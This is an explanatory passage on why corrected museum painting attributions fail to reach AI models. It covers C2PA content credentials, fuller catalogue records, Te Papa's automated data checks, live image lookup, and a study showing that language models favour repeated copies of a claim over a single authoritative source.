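More companies are adding support for C2PA. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that the Norwegian supplier has added the standard to its software for managing image collections. C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. But companies differ in which images they sign. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures edited with AI.

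A manifest that reaches a developer intact may still have no effect on training. LAION's program took its captions from alt text, and an image encoder receives only the picture. To use a signed caption, the developer would have to extract it from the file and add it to the training text. No published study appears to have measured how often developers do this.

A manifest can also include a request that developers not train on the picture. IPTC lists this among the opt-out methods that the European Commission was assessing in 2026. For a museum that has corrected a caption, opting out has the same drawback as blocking crawlers.

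### Records that keep the rejected names

A catalogue record can contain several attributions, each with its own author, date and evidence. For the looted portrait that turned up in Argentina, it might look like this:

| Painter | Who made the attribution | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuseppe Ghislandi | Jacques Goudstikker's inventory | Before the looting | Not known |
| Giacomo Ceruti | Roberto Longhi | 1927 | Not recorded here |
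| Giacomo Ceruti | Mina Gregori | 1984 | Not recorded here |
| Giacomo Ceruti | Specialists for the Argentine courts | 2025–26 | Unidealised sitter, careful treatment of the clothes |

A caption reduces this to "Giacomo Ceruti, *Portrait of a Lady*", omitting that the attribution rests largely on style and that an inventory names someone else. Anyone who finds the 2025 news reports about Ghislandi can't tell whether the reports are out of date or the museum is wrong.

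Developers could keep more of the record by writing longer training captions, such as "attributed to Giacomo Ceruti, formerly attributed to Giuseppe Ghislandi". A generative model could learn which name follows which phrase. A contrastive model might benefit less, because training moves the image's embedding closer to that of the whole caption, including the rejected name. This could strengthen the image's association with Ghislandi, although nobody appears to have tested it.

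Corrections also have to reach every related record within the museum. At Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, Gareth Watkins runs automated checks every quarter on a database of more than a million objects and specimens. He started with 21 tests in April 2024 and had more than 60 about a year later, he writes in *Keeping our collections data in good health*. The tests list records for staff to review, such as those with missing titles, duplicate registration numbers or dates in the future.

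Some of the tests compare records or fields that should agree. One finds specimens whose written region doesn't match their map coordinates. Another finds tissue samples whose species name differs from that of the main animal or plant specimen, which can happen when an expert reidentifies the specimen and nobody updates the samples' records. A similar test could compare a painting's maker field with the alt text on the museum's website.

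These checks can find a half-finished correction, but not a wrong name that appears consistently in every field. Watkins does not say how many errors the checks have found. The checks also leave snapshots of the data, so staff can see what changed from one quarter to the next.

Old labels can be evidence too, and are worth keeping because a later expert may find that the original was right. A reader commented on Watkins's article that someone at Te Papa had replaced the original labels of snail specimens. Watkins did not know of the case, but replied that the database can store earlier numbers, inscriptions and notes.

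### Looking up the record

An assistant could run a reverse image search on a museum's collection and read the current record before answering, instead of relying on the name it learned in training. Unlike the description searches in the Tow Center's test, an exact match avoids confusing the image with a similar one.

Searching by image works best if the search covers museums' own records. A search of the whole web could find a perfect match on a poster shop's page and return the shop's false caption, because a match shows that two files contain the same image, not that either caption is true.

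Even if the search finds both the museum's corrected record and the old copies, the model still has to choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 language models resolve such conflicts. They gave the models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, artworks and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and they varied the source named above each table.

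Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But when two social media users gave the same table and one government agency gave a different one, every model favoured the social media version. Showing the same user's table twice had nearly as strong an effect, which suggests that the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than independent support.

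| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Version the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

The points measure how far the probability of an answer shifted. The result suggests that, for captions, a dozen copies of an old attribution could outweigh one corrected museum record, even in a model that would choose the museum over any single copy. However, the experiment included no museum sources and no pictures.

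The last row suggests a remedy. A search system could group copies of the same caption and show the text once, with a list of the websites that use it. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing repetition is much harder with real web pages than with the identical tables in their study.

They also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. Combining extra training with a credibility prompt worked better, reducing the effect by 78 to 79 per cent in Gemma 3 4B, the only model they trained.

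Simply asking a model to judge its sources may achieve little. In a preliminary experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess the trustworthiness of the documents it had found before revising its answers to TruthfulQA questions. The score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

An assistant should also be able to reject a false correction. If it accepts every recent change, it could be misled by a scam like Aldwin Sturdivant's false photo credits. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the choice between conflicting sources an unresolved problem and proposes testing models with both verified updates and plausible false ones.

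For paintings, researchers could test an assistant on 100 genuine reattributions and 100 invented ones with equally convincing wording. An assistant that accepted 90 of the genuine changes and 85 of the invented ones would barely be distinguishing between them. No published evaluation appears to have tested this, or to have measured how much an exact image match with a live museum record reduces misattribution.

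### One caption, the day after its correction

The earlier example had a portrait with 20 copies and 14 false captions. Suppose one of those false captions is on the museum's own page and a curator corrects it. The table shows what each provenance signal could then do in theory.

| Signal | The next day | After a new crawl and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | No effect on existing models | The museum's label could bring up the true name |
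| Signed file | The museum can sign the new name, but old signed files stay valid | Helps only if developers extract the signed caption |
| Fuller record | Readers can see both names and the reason for the change | Helps only if the training caption includes these details |
| Live lookup | An assistant can give the true name at once | Works as before, without depending on retraining |

If the model learned the museum's caption well, adding the museum's label to the prompt could reduce the probability of the false name from the 72 per cent calculated earlier to nearly zero, because the only matching caption would be the corrected one. But the model would have to learn this from a single caption, and in the experiment with actors' faces, one caption was usually not enough.

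Live lookup is the only one of the four that could correct the answers of a model already in use, but it depends on which part of the museum's data the assistant reads. If the curator corrects the catalogue record but the page's alt text keeps the old name, the assistant could repeat the false attribution and cite the museum as its source.
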